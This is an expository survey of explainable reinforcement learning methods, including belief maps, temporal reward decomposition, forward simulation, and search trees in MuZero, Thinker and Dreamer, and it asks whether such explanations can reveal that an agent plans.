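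Yau and colleagues' own solution is to record the missing information during training. A belief map $H(s,a)$ is an array with one entry for every state and action that might follow if the agent takes $a$ in $s$. Each entry is the expected number of visits, with a visit counting for less the later it comes. Whenever Q-learning changes a value, the method changes the matching map:

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

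Here $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is an array with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning update with the array in place of the reward.

For the fork, suppose every entry starts at zero and $\alpha = 1$. After one walk down the right branch, the map for the right turn contains only the turn itself. Each further walk adds the next move. After the fourth walk, the map has 1 for the turn and 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the three moves after it. Only the last move has a reward, which is 10, so multiplying the map by the rewards gives $0.729 \times 10 = 7.29$. The Q-value of the right turn also reaches 7.29 on the fourth walk.

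This agreement is what Yau and colleagues call consistency. A belief map is consistent with the Q-table if, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

where $R(s',a')$ is the reward for taking $a'$ in $s'$. They prove by induction that the condition holds after every update. At the start both tables contain only zeros, so both sides are zero. Now suppose that the condition holds before some update, and multiply the new map by the rewards. The part kept from the old map gives $(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)$. The array marking the present position picks out the reward just earned, $r_t$. The next state's map gives the next state's best Q-value. Together they make

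$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\big)$$

which is exactly what Q-learning writes into its own table. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Versions of it cover Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the end of an attempt before updating, and double Q-learning, which keeps two tables to avoid overestimating values.

The map matches the values after every update, including early in training when the values are badly wrong. This makes it useful for debugging, since a mistaken value comes with a map of the mistaken expectations behind it. But a map can match the values and still be a poor forecast.

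Belief maps closely resemble the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) defines it as the expected discounted number of visits to each state after a given state and action, and gets the Q-value by multiplying these visits by the rewards and summing. The usual reason for learning one is flexibility. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that an agent that stores the dynamics separately from the reward doesn't have to relearn its values from scratch when the reward changes. Yau and colleagues instead need the map to agree with the particular values the agent has learned. The agent never consults the map, so deleting it after training wouldn't change the agent's choices.

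Deep Q-learning replaces the Q-table with a neural network, and a second network learns the map. The guarantee then no longer holds. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the base case of the proof: the networks start with random weights, so the map multiplied by the rewards doesn't initially equal the Q-value. Starting both networks at zero output wouldn't repair the proof, because one training step changes a network's outputs for many states at once, and nothing ensures that the two networks' outputs change consistently with each other. At best, both networks end up close to the true values.

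The two networks can also differ considerably in input and size. In one of Yau and colleagues' experiments, the agent's network received four continuous measurements, while the belief network received only a coarse label that sorted those measurements into one of 162 bins. The belief network also had more and larger layers. A future produced by such a network is another system's estimate of where the agent will go, so an error in that estimate needn't be an error in the agent.

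### Blackjack, a balanced pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks. The first was a simplified blackjack game in which the agent could only take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). They trained a tabular agent on 500,000 games. With a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for "hit" showed the agent taking cards until its total was high. The map peaked at 20, as expected when so many cards are worth 10.

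Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games, using a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. The second agent's belief map overstated the chance of going bust after a hit, and the agent stuck too early. No single card can bust a hand of 7, so the losses it expected must come after further hits. An engineer can see from the map that the agent's caution comes from mistaken expectations about the cards, which a recording of its play would not reveal. This is probably the best case for belief maps. The agent looked up a number that already included the exaggerated danger, rather than weighing up the danger of later cards as it played.

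In *cartpole*, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The belief maps here didn't match the paths that the researchers got by running the agent forward in the simulator. Yau and colleagues think this is because the table agent sees only which bin the cart and pole are in. The simulator involves no chance, so a run from the same starting point always goes the same way. But many slightly different positions share a bin, and in a task this sensitive they soon lead to different places. The map averages over all of them, so it is more spread out than any one run.

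Their explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it, which they could have done by making the bins smaller, for instance. If it is right, both pictures are correct. The simulation shows where this cart will go, so it is the better one for forecasting. The map is more useful for understanding why the agent values a push to the left, because it shows the mixture of experience behind the agent's values.

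In the third task, a taxi collected a passenger and drove to a destination on a small grid. Early in a trip, the map overlaid several possible routes, including both the outward and the return journey. As the taxi moved, the map narrowed to the single shortest path to the goal, because fewer routes remained possible from each new position. The table was fixed, so the narrowing did not show the agent making up its mind.

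Yau and colleagues also subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one, to show how the agent's expected futures differed between them. In one position, the best action was east (value 7.71) and the second best was south (7.08). The maps showed two separate routes, which the researchers describe as equally good and as a real case of the ambiguity in their theorem. In another position, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. The contrasts for a deep Q-learning taxi were similar but noticeably fuzzier.

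Comparisons like these are the closest a belief map comes to showing rejected alternatives. They are weak evidence that the agent evaluated any routes, because the agent compared only two value estimates, 7.71 and 7.08, and it was the researchers who compared the routes.

The method works best where people can easily draw the state space. For harder problems, Yau and colleagues suggest mapping human concepts instead of raw states. A chess program could then explain a move by showing that it may lead to a pinned knight.

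### When the reward is expected

A belief map loses most information about timing because it adds together visits at every future step. That's why the taxi's outward and return journeys appeared on top of each other. An entry of 0.5 may mean a certain visit some way off or an unlikely visit soon. With no discounting, as in the blackjack and cartpole experiments, the entries contain no information about timing.

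Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, keep the timing and give up the states. In temporal reward decomposition, a network outputs a list for each action instead of a single Q-value:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\;\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\;\; \ldots,\;\; \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\;\; \sum_{i \ge N}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+i}]\Big)$$

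The first $N$ entries are the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last is the total discounted reward it expects after that. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value, but the Q-value alone doesn't determine the entries, because many different lists have the same total.

The example in the paper is a drone that can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each or up to a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lists are:

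| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

From the totals alone, one direction looks slightly better than the other. The lists show that both lead to the same number of points and that the drone goes down only because it gets the coins sooner that way.

The network learns its list much as Q-learning learns a value. After each move, the reward just received becomes the target for the first entry. The next state's list supplies the other targets, each moved one place later and discounted, since a reward three steps from the next state is four steps from this one. Wrong entries can still add up to the right total, and when the network was trained on the total alone, its entries failed to settle on the correct rewards.

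Towers and colleagues tested this on Atari video games. They used existing deep Q-learning agents as teachers to train new networks with the longer output. In one set of runs, the new agents scored slightly higher than their teachers on all three games, with 1,444 against 1,324 in *Space Invaders*, for example. Training was only about 10% slower. However, the resulting lists describe the new agents' expectations. The old agents might have divided their expectations over time differently, even with similar play and similar total values.

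In *Space Invaders*, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, Towers and colleagues had an agent predict its rewards for the next 40 steps. On one screen, it gave high probabilities to rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead. It expected a third reward after 23 or 24 steps and a fourth somewhere between steps 30 and 40. The regular gaps fit the game, since the player can't fire continuously. The timing of the later rewards is less certain, as expected, because both the game and the agent's actions involve some randomness.

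An agent could produce a chart like this without choosing its shots in advance, even though the chart looks very much like a schedule. An agent that fires at whatever is in front of it would still hit aliens at fairly regular intervals, and a network with enough experience of its own play could learn to predict when those hits will come.

The method can also compare two actions. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the researchers compared firing now with doing nothing. The expected reward came earlier with firing than with waiting, and then the two forecasts converged. Towers and colleagues suggest that an agent that held its fire would shoot a moment later. So the choice on that screen affected only the near future, although the forecast extends 40 steps ahead.

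Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, criticise belief maps for leaving out time. Their method forecasts both rewards and events at each future step, including the probability of an event such as picking up a passenger. It learns the expected total over the next step, the next two steps, and so on, then subtracts each total from the following one to get the contribution of a single step. They applied it to a taxi with limited fuel. In one position, with 10 units of fuel, the forecast had the taxi collecting the passenger after 4 or 5 steps. With 9 units, it had the taxi refuelling first and collecting the passenger from about step 18. Comparing the two forecasts reveals a threshold in the policy that a single value would not show.

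Ruggeri and colleagues checked their forecasts against exact calculations. The average squared errors were tiny, at most about 0.0006, but some probabilities were off by 0.28 for actions the policy chose, and the worst error for actions it rejected was about 0.78. The averages therefore understate the risk to an operator who relies on one forecast of a rejected action.

They also trained their explainer after the taxi had learned its policy. The explainer had access to the policy and to further experience of the environment, so this doesn't contradict the ambiguity theorem. But the forecast may draw on events that played no part in the agent's training. *TalkToAgent* goes further and uses a simulator to split a Q-value over time. Such forecasts may be more accurate than a belief map, but they are weaker evidence of what the agent's own values are based on.

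Reward timing can be hard for people to interpret. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a *Ms. Pacman* agent was pursuing. Given a chart and a written summary of the next 40 expected rewards, they were right 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Most of the advantage over guessing came from an agent trained to lose a life quickly, since it was the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy on the other three goals was close to chance. With videos of the agent's past behaviour in similar situations, accuracy was 53.0%. Participants were often overconfident. The expected rewards may have been accurate, but in this game most people couldn't identify the agent's goal from them.

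### Far-sighted or planning?

Both methods can help distinguish far-sighted agents from short-sighted ones. At the fork, with a discount factor of 0.9, the reward lists are (1, 0, 0, 0) for left and (0, 0, 0, 7.29) for right. The lists show that the agent gives up an immediate reward for a later one. With a factor of 0.4, the list for right becomes (0, 0, 0, 0.64) and the agent goes left. The observer needs both lists, because a list of late rewards alone doesn't show that the agent gave anything up.

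Neither method can distinguish planners from reactive agents. Belief maps and reward lists are averages that depend only on the environment and the policy, so accurate ones are identical for the searching agent and the table agent. Maps learned during training might differ if the agents had different experiences, but the differences would come from those experiences rather than from how the agents choose actions.

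Yau and colleagues' most precise guarantee applies to tabular agents, which don't plan when they act. The belief map for the right turn contains the entire route to the 10, but the agent never uses the map to choose an action.

Temporal reward decomposition more plausibly shows something the agent uses. Its list comes from the agent's own network, exists when the agent chooses, and affects the action, because the agent adds up the entries before comparing totals. A large enough change to the entry for the distant reward would make the agent turn the other way. But the list contains rewards without the moves that earn them, so it isn't a course of action. The timing of the rewards also makes no difference to the choice once the agent has added up the entries.

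A deep network might carry out some form of search internally before it outputs its values. Neither method would detect this or rule it out. To find out, someone would have to examine how the network computes the values, which Yau and colleagues explicitly don't attempt.

### Does an intended outcome require a plan?

Yau and colleagues call the futures in their belief maps "intended outcomes". They could fairly argue that intention, as they use the word, doesn't require planning. They wanted to identify the expected future states that lead an agent to prefer one action to another, and a belief map provides these for a tabular agent.

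Other definitions give this reply some support. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose that turning left at the fork also led to the 10, after the same delay. Left would then be at least as good as right, so the table agent plausibly turned right to get the 10. An agent can meet this definition without comparing routes, because the definition concerns what makes the action worthwhile. It is still a little awkward to apply to a table agent, because the paper also discusses a requirement that the agent foresee the outcome, and a stored 7.29 is a very limited kind of foresight.

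*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) follows a stricter tradition, that of the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which an intention is a mental state whose content is a state of affairs that the agent aims at and commits to. The table agent has no such commitment. It looks up its values again in every cell, and it keeps going towards the 10 only because those values happen to favour the same route each time.

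The reply successfully defends the definition, since a table agent can have intended outcomes in Yau and colleagues' sense. But a reader may infer more from the word "intended" than the definition supports. Yau and colleagues warn that attributing the wrong intention to an agent could lead to harmful repairs or misplaced blame, and they say their proofs rule this out for table-based Q-learning. The proofs do rule out a mismatch between the map and the values, but an engineer who sees a route on the screen could still wrongly assume that the agent will look for another if that route is blocked.

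Some of the wording in the literature encourages that assumption. Towers's thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), argues that learning to maximise reward over a whole sequence of actions "implies that agents think temporally". It also makes the more careful claim that a Q-value implicitly encodes expectations about the future. This is true of the table agent, whose Q-value of 7.29 would have been different without the reward of 10. But the table agent doesn't think temporally, at least if that means working through what will happen next.

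## Futures simulated by running the agent forward

Running the agent forward requires only a trained policy and a simulator that predicts how the world will respond, whereas belief maps and reward lists require extra training. Starting from the agent's current state, the explainer generates a rollout by alternating between the policy, which chooses an action, and the simulator, which predicts the result. If chance is involved, it generates many rollouts. It then summarizes them in a form a person can understand, such as a video, the most common route or a sentence.

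For the table agent at the fork, this gives the route "right, forward, forward, forward" and a reward of 10. To produce this route, the explainer consulted the policy in four cells. The agent at the fork had consulted it only in its current cell, where it compared 1 with 7.29. The other three actions are correct, but the agent had not yet chosen them, so the imagined future came entirely from the explainer.

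Ruggeri and colleagues trace the approach to a 2018 method by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues. That method compares the agent's most likely route with the route of a policy closer to what the user expected. Ruggeri and colleagues object that it needs a complete model of the environment and shows only one path, which may leave out much of what could happen. A learned world model removes the need for a complete one, but its small errors build up with each simulated step.

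### Summarising the runs

In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) made early use of a learned model for this purpose. Their agent had to cross a small grid, collect fuel and reach a goal while a pursuer chased it. They ran the agent inside its world model to generate imagined attempts, then fitted decision trees (flow charts of simple questions) to predict what the agent would do and whether it would succeed. Trees built from imagined attempts predicted 85.91% of real outcomes, compared with 86.92% for trees built from real attempts. They predicted the agent's current "strategy" 75.52% of the time, compared with 78.36% for trees built from real attempts. These figures overstate how well the trees predict, because some categories were much more common than others. When every strategy counted equally, accuracy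 fell to about 38% for trees built from imagined attempts and 44% for those built from real ones.

Acharya and colleagues assigned the strategy labels in hindsight. If the agent's next milestone was the goal, each step on the way there counted as going for the goal. They admit that they use the word "strategy" loosely. Their agent did plan, since it searched its world model before every move, but the labels didn't come from that search. A reactive agent that took the same steps would have received the same labels.

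Other summaries leave the labelling to an algorithm. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) cuts the runs of simulated robots into 20-step segments and groups similar ones. It then trains models to imitate the robot's policy, leaving out one group at a time, and measures how the rewards change. This can show that long leaps increase speed but use more energy, though not whether the robot weighed speed against energy before it leapt.

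### SPOT's tree of likely futures

SPOT, the traffic-light tool by Gozlan and Goldman, keeps several possible futures and compares them. It builds its tree as follows:

1. It draws 100 actions from the policy in the present state and groups identical ones. If 80 keep the current lights and 20 switch them, the tree gets two branches, labelled 80 and 20.
2. The simulator works out where each branch leads. SPOT draws another 100 actions there, and stops after three levels.
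3. It picks out two paths. The "chosen" path follows the most frequent action at every level. The alternative starts with the second most frequent action and follows the most frequent one after that.
4. It tracks six quantities along each path, including rewards, queue lengths and the agent's own value estimates, and labels each as rising, falling or flat.
5. Each comparison between the paths casts a vote for one of them. The total becomes a label for the human operator: TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

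Gozlan and Goldman prove that with enough samples, the most frequent action at a state will almost certainly be the one the policy makes most probable. When a policy gives $k$ actions nearly equal probability, the two disagree about $(k-1)/k$ of the time, or three times in four for the four light settings. The proofs cover how accurately the tree represents the policy's action probabilities, but not how the policy computes them.

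Even the preferences need care when an agent stores action values instead of probabilities. SPOT converts the values with a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. For the table agent at the fork,

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{7.29}} \approx 0.002$$

so about five times out of six, 100 samples would contain no left turn and the tree would have no alternative to show. If the designer had divided every reward by ten, the agent would behave exactly as before, but the tree would send about 35 samples in 100 to the left. The branch labels therefore depend partly on the units of reward.

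A tree three levels deep would also stop one move short of the reward of 10. The reward would appear only through the agent's value estimates, which rise from 7.29 at the fork to 8.1, 9 and 10 along the route. These estimates do belong to the agent, but they are the same stored information as before. Their rise means little, since discounted values increase on the way to any reward.

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on one simulated crossroads. The agent chose a light setting every five seconds, so the tree covered the next 15 seconds. Ten minutes into the run, they placed a stationary car in one lane, too far back for the agent's sensors to detect it or the queue behind it. Ten seconds later, SPOT labelled the agent's choice INTERVENE and recommended a different setting. At a later step, with the lane still blocked, it labelled the choice TRUST. They contrast SPOT with SHAP, which scores how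 much each input contributed to a single decision. SHAP explained the choice using sensor readings that looked normal, and its explanation did not indicate a problem.

The example shows that a forecast can contain information missing from a list of important inputs. But the agent couldn't see the car, so if the car caused the warning, the information came from the simulator, which included the car. At a real junction, someone would first have to add the car to the simulator. It's also unclear whether the car caused the warning, because a queue has little time to form in ten seconds and Gozlan and Goldman don't compare the same moment with the lane clear. They also don't report whether the recommended setting shortened the wait, and they leave tests with human operators to future work.

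They liken SPOT's tree to the trees of planning systems, which expose an agent's reasoning about possible futures. But the trees are alike only in shape, since their traffic agent is an ordinary actor-critic network with no built-in search. An INTERVENE label even counts slightly against planning, because if the agent had compared those two futures and acted on the result, it would presumably have picked the other one.

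### What the world should have looked like

When a household robot does something odd, its user may care more about what caused the behavior than about where the robot will go next. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, show the user a picture of the world in which the robot would have behaved as expected. They build on DreamerV3, a background-planning system that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it.

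They add a *reverse world model*, which predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed it, and train it on the agent's recorded experience played backwards. When a user asks why the agent didn't take some other action, the ordinary world model predicts where that action would have led. The reverse model then works back to a state that could have come before, which is shown to the user as the state the agent needed to be in.

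That last step doesn't quite follow, because the reverse model estimates which states tend to precede a result, and the policy may not prefer the action in those states. Suppose a user asks why the table agent didn't turn left. The left turn leads to the reward of 1, and the only state before that is the fork, so the explanation would be a picture of the fork, where the agent turns right. Feeding the predicted state back to the policy would catch such cases, but Singh and colleagues don't report doing this.

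The researchers tested the images on 70 people, who watched agents fail to make coffee in a Minecraft-like world. The recipes were odd (lava was one ingredient) so that participants couldn't work out the cause from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had tampered with one object. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected. They then chose which of four objects had been tampered with and which of four things had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

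| What the researchers changed | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The group with images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long per scenario.

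This is a large effect, but the set-up made it easier to get. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent to a single unchanging room so that any change would cause it to make mistakes. An image of what the agent expected was therefore close to an image of the original room, and participants could compare it with the changed room to find the differences. A third group given an ordinary picture of the original room would have shown how much the reverse model added.

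The explanation is still useful to someone who can't retrain the robot but can put the stove back where it was. It also suits a reactive agent unusually well, because it describes the conditions under which a learned response works. A planner with an accurate model of the altered kitchen could have walked to the stove's new position.

### Why a reactive agent gets a purposeful future

A simulated route looks purposeful because training shaped the policy to reach reward and the simulator shows it doing so. Any policy can be simulated this way, including the non-planning one that Chung and colleagues ran forward. The next section covers how well the simulation predicts such an agent. Using the agent's own world model brings the simulated route closer to what the agent might expect, but the explainer, rather than the agent, still runs the model.

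The method can also miss a plan that exists. Suppose somebody has removed the reward of 10 from the end of the right branch, but the searching agent's world model still includes it. At the fork, the agent plans to collect the reward and turns right. An accurate simulator shows it arriving at an empty cell. The simulation predicts the outcome better than the agent's plan does, but it leaves out the expected reward that explains the turn.

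In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) replay a trained agent's games and fit a causal graph to them, which shows, for instance, that more barracks lead to more soldiers. They say the graph is meant to match the agent's behaviour over those games, not to recover its internal reasoning.

### What people conclude

Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps after a given position. All eight answers were right when the players had the causal graph, and four were right when they didn't have it but could look back at earlier positions and see importance scores for each feature. The researchers call this exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to support much stronger conclusions. The study aimed partly to find out whether the players gained insight into the agent's strategic planning, but the question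 with right and wrong answers was about what would happen next.

An earlier study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), had a much weaker result. The researchers wanted to show people how an agent behaves in places it doesn't normally visit. They ran an agent in a four-room grid, interrupted it, had a second policy steer it somewhere unusual, and recorded what the agent did from there. Participants watched ten of these videos. They then saw the agent start in a room where it usually failed, and tried to pick what it actually did next from three options.

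They were right 36.38% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. People who had watched ordinary runs were right 4% of the time, and those who had watched moments the agent treated as critical were right 14.58% of the time. Each group had only ten people. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, Frost and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods.

The scores far below chance are more informative than the 36.38%. Random guessing would be unlikely to produce a score of 4%, so something in the ordinary videos misled participants. One of the wrong options showed an agent that always succeeded in the new room, and Frost and colleagues noticed that participants tended to assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. If that assumption caused the low scores, these viewers saw the agent reach its goal repeatedly and concluded that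 it could reach it from anywhere. A good planner could, but this agent had only learned what to do from one room.

People seem able to learn something about an agent's goal by watching it. In the *Ms. Pacman* study by Towers and colleagues, participants did best with recorded videos and scored near chance, at 28.7% and 22.5%, with two explanations that covered only the next action. But when the videos showed the agent that was trying to lose a life, 49 answers in 100 gave it a more sensible goal, surviving or hunting ghosts, and only 45 were correct.

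None of these studies asked people whether the agent had planned. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) came closer, though its agent was a human commuter. Participants saw the commuter take the same route home two or eight times, and then a shortcut opened. A planner would take the shortcut, but someone acting from habit might not. After two repetitions, 94% of participants predicted that the commuter would take it, and after eight, 86% did. They probably overestimated planning, since Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people missed half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions. The participants could think of habit as an explanation, because about half of them gave it once they learned that the commuter had kept to the old route.

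There is some reason to expect the same with machines. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people explain a car's manoeuvres and 382 others rate the explanations. People referred to mental states just as readily when they believed the car was driving itself. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's purpose, the better and more trustworthy the raters found it. Gyevnar and colleagues say such explanations are useful among people because someone who intends to drive home will find another way if the usual road is closed. A simulated route to a destination invites the same inference about a car, but the inference can fail if the car is reactive. Observers don't always think in terms of purposes, though. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), one person watching an agent learn to cross a grid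 described it as following a fixed pattern of steps down and to the right.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes scoring people on whether they can infer an agent's goals from simulated sequences. People could be scored similarly on whether they can tell a planner from a reactive agent, but if the two agents had identical policies, their simulated futures would match and nobody could do better than chance. In that case, the useful measure would be how often people called both agents planners.

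### When prediction is enough

Many users don't need to know how an agent chose. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats an explanation as good if it helps someone predict what the system will do on related inputs. Forward simulation can do well by this standard. It shows which outcomes are likely, which branches end badly and how two actions differ in their consequences. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes such previews for people who supervise language-model agents. A user could look at several ways a travel booking might unfold before approving a step. The paper distinguishes this from planning because the previews are meant to help the user understand the options, not to find the best one.

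Simulation can answer some questions that seem to require knowledge of the mechanism. To find out whether a car will reroute when a road closes, an engineer can close the road in the simulator and run the car's policy. If the car drives up to the barrier and stops, the engineer learns that it doesn't reroute, without knowing whether it plans. The simulator must include any signal the car would receive about the closure, such as a traffic bulletin. If the agent keeps learning after release, the simulation must include that learning too.

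The engineer also has to think of the closed road beforehand. For changes that nobody has simulated, knowing how the agent chooses would give some guide to what it will do.

In the traffic case, the operator wants to know which light setting leads to the shortest queues. With a good simulator, the operator could compare all four settings, including any that the policy never samples, and act on the results. The operator would then be planning with the simulator, and would depend little on the agent's reasoning or recommendation.

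## Futures the agent computes before it acts

Some agents run rollouts before each action, so an explainer can record these futures instead of generating them with a simulator. The agent therefore had the recorded future available when it chose its action. Whether the rollout affected that choice depends on the agent's design, and for some designs this can be determined only by experiment.

### MuZero's search tree

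*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns to play games without being given the rules. One network function turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers. A second function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third function takes a hidden state and outputs a value estimate and a probability for each action, called the *prior*.

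Before each move, MuZero combines these functions in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible futures over many simulations:

1. A simulation starts at the present state and moves down the tree, taking the action with the highest score at each state.
2. When it reaches an action that no simulation has tried there, the model predicts the reward and the next state, and the third function supplies a value estimate and a prior for that state.
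3. The search adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value estimate at its end, and updates the average return of every action on the path.

The score in the first step is roughly

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average return found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $P$ is the prior, $N$ counts earlier simulations that took the action, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term sends simulations to actions that the prior favours but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as an action's count grows, so most simulations end up going through the actions with the best returns. MuZero then chooses its move by these counts, and in the simplest version it takes the most visited action.

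Suppose MuZero is at the fork with accurate predictions and a prior of one half for each turn. The right turn averages 7.29 and the left turn averages 1, and about 45 of 50 simulations go right. We know this agent plans because its program requires it to form futures, evaluate them and act on the result.

The futures may still be hard to interpret. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's model only to predict rewards, values and action probabilities, so its hidden states don't have to resemble the game. MuZero's plan is therefore a sequence of actions with predicted rewards, and showing pictures of the expected positions would require a differently trained model.

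### An agent that learns how to search

In *Thinker*, by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, the agent learns its own search procedure. Before each real action, it typically takes 19 imaginary ones in a learned world model. After each imaginary action, it can continue from the predicted state or return to the present and start another rollout. It sees a running summary of the search, including the average and best return found after each action. Only real actions earn reward, so training favours imaginary actions that lead to better real ones.

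An agent trained with Thinker played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In one recorded position, the agent imagined four rollouts in which it pushed different boxes. The third reached the highest predicted return, 7.56, and the agent followed that rollout for its next five moves. Overall, the agent solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without a world model.

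Thinker's agent is free to ignore its rollouts, so they may not affect its actions. The gap in solving rates is good evidence that it does use them, though the agent with the model also gets 19 extra steps of computation per move. Work on learning to search predates Thinker. Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017) built an agent that could take a variable number of imagination steps before acting, and tested it on a maze and a control problem in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*.

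### Dreamer's dreams

DreamerV3, the background planner used for the pictures of expected kitchens in the previous section, also imagines many futures, but only during training. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that DreamerV3's world model generates imagined trajectories from states stored in memory, and an actor and a critic learn from them. In the real environment, the actor just outputs an action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts the Dreamer family with its predecessor PlaNet, which used its model to optimise actions when choosing them.

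At the fork, Dreamer would be like the table agent that replayed its route between attempts. Dreamer's dreams explain how its policy came to favour turning right, but they aren't the agent's reasons for doing so on a given occasion.

Deleting DreamerV3's world model would disable the agent even if it did not plan. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes the encoder that compresses observations for the actor as part of that model. An experimenter who removed the model and saw performance collapse might wrongly conclude that the agent had been planning, when the actor had only lost its information about the present.

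Policies trained this way can work toward goals many steps away. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report that Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from recordings and from practice in its world model, without playing the real game.

### Predicting an agent's next five actions

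The main controlled comparison of these kinds of agent is the experiment by Chung and colleagues, who trained four agents on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly. DRC is a recurrent network that has no world model but behaves in some ways like a planner. IMPALA is an ordinary actor-critic agent that shows no such behaviour.

For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's next five actions from the current position and action. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. They trained the predictor on up to 50,000 recorded steps and tested it on 10,000 others. They then also gave it information from inside the agent. For MuZero this was the most visited rollout, for Thinker all the rollouts and search summaries, for DRC its hidden activity at every internal step, and for IMPALA the activity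 of its last convolutional layer.

Giving the predictor MuZero's plan raised its accuracy from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain, while the hidden activity of DRC and IMPALA gave a moderate, much smaller one.

A second task was to predict whether the agent would step on a certain tile within five moves. The researchers had painted this tile blue, but stepping on it had no effect on the game. The activity of DRC and IMPALA didn't help with this prediction at all, probably because those agents had no reason to represent a tile that never affected their reward. The explicit planners' plans did help, because their world models had been trained to predict the whole picture, including the blue tile. Explicit planners therefore have a practical advantage for an observer who cares about an event that the agent's designers left out of the reward.

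Chung and colleagues then tried forward simulation. They ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in separately trained world models and gave the rollouts to the predictors. The predictors were more accurate with these rollouts than they had been with MuZero's and Thinker's own plans. The world models were so close to the real game that the agents behaved almost identically in both.

### Why good prediction doesn't identify planning

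IMPALA does not compute futures before it acts, but a simulated future predicted its behaviour better than MuZero's real plan predicted MuZero's. A rollout predicts well if it contains the states the agent will reach and the actions it will take there. A plan can contain these because the agent follows it, and a simulation can because it queries the same policy that will later choose the real actions. In a game without randomness, simulation with a perfect model would predict with complete accuracy the behaviour of any agent that always takes the action its policy ranks highest, whether or not the agent plans.

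MuZero's rise from 40% to 87% doesn't show that it plans either. Training makes MuZero's prior imitate the results of its searches, and the prior in turn steers later searches. A modified MuZero that ran the search, recorded the plan and then acted on the prior alone would often make the same moves, and the recorded plan would probably still predict them well. We know that the real MuZero acts on its search because we can read its program, and the 87% is not further evidence of this.

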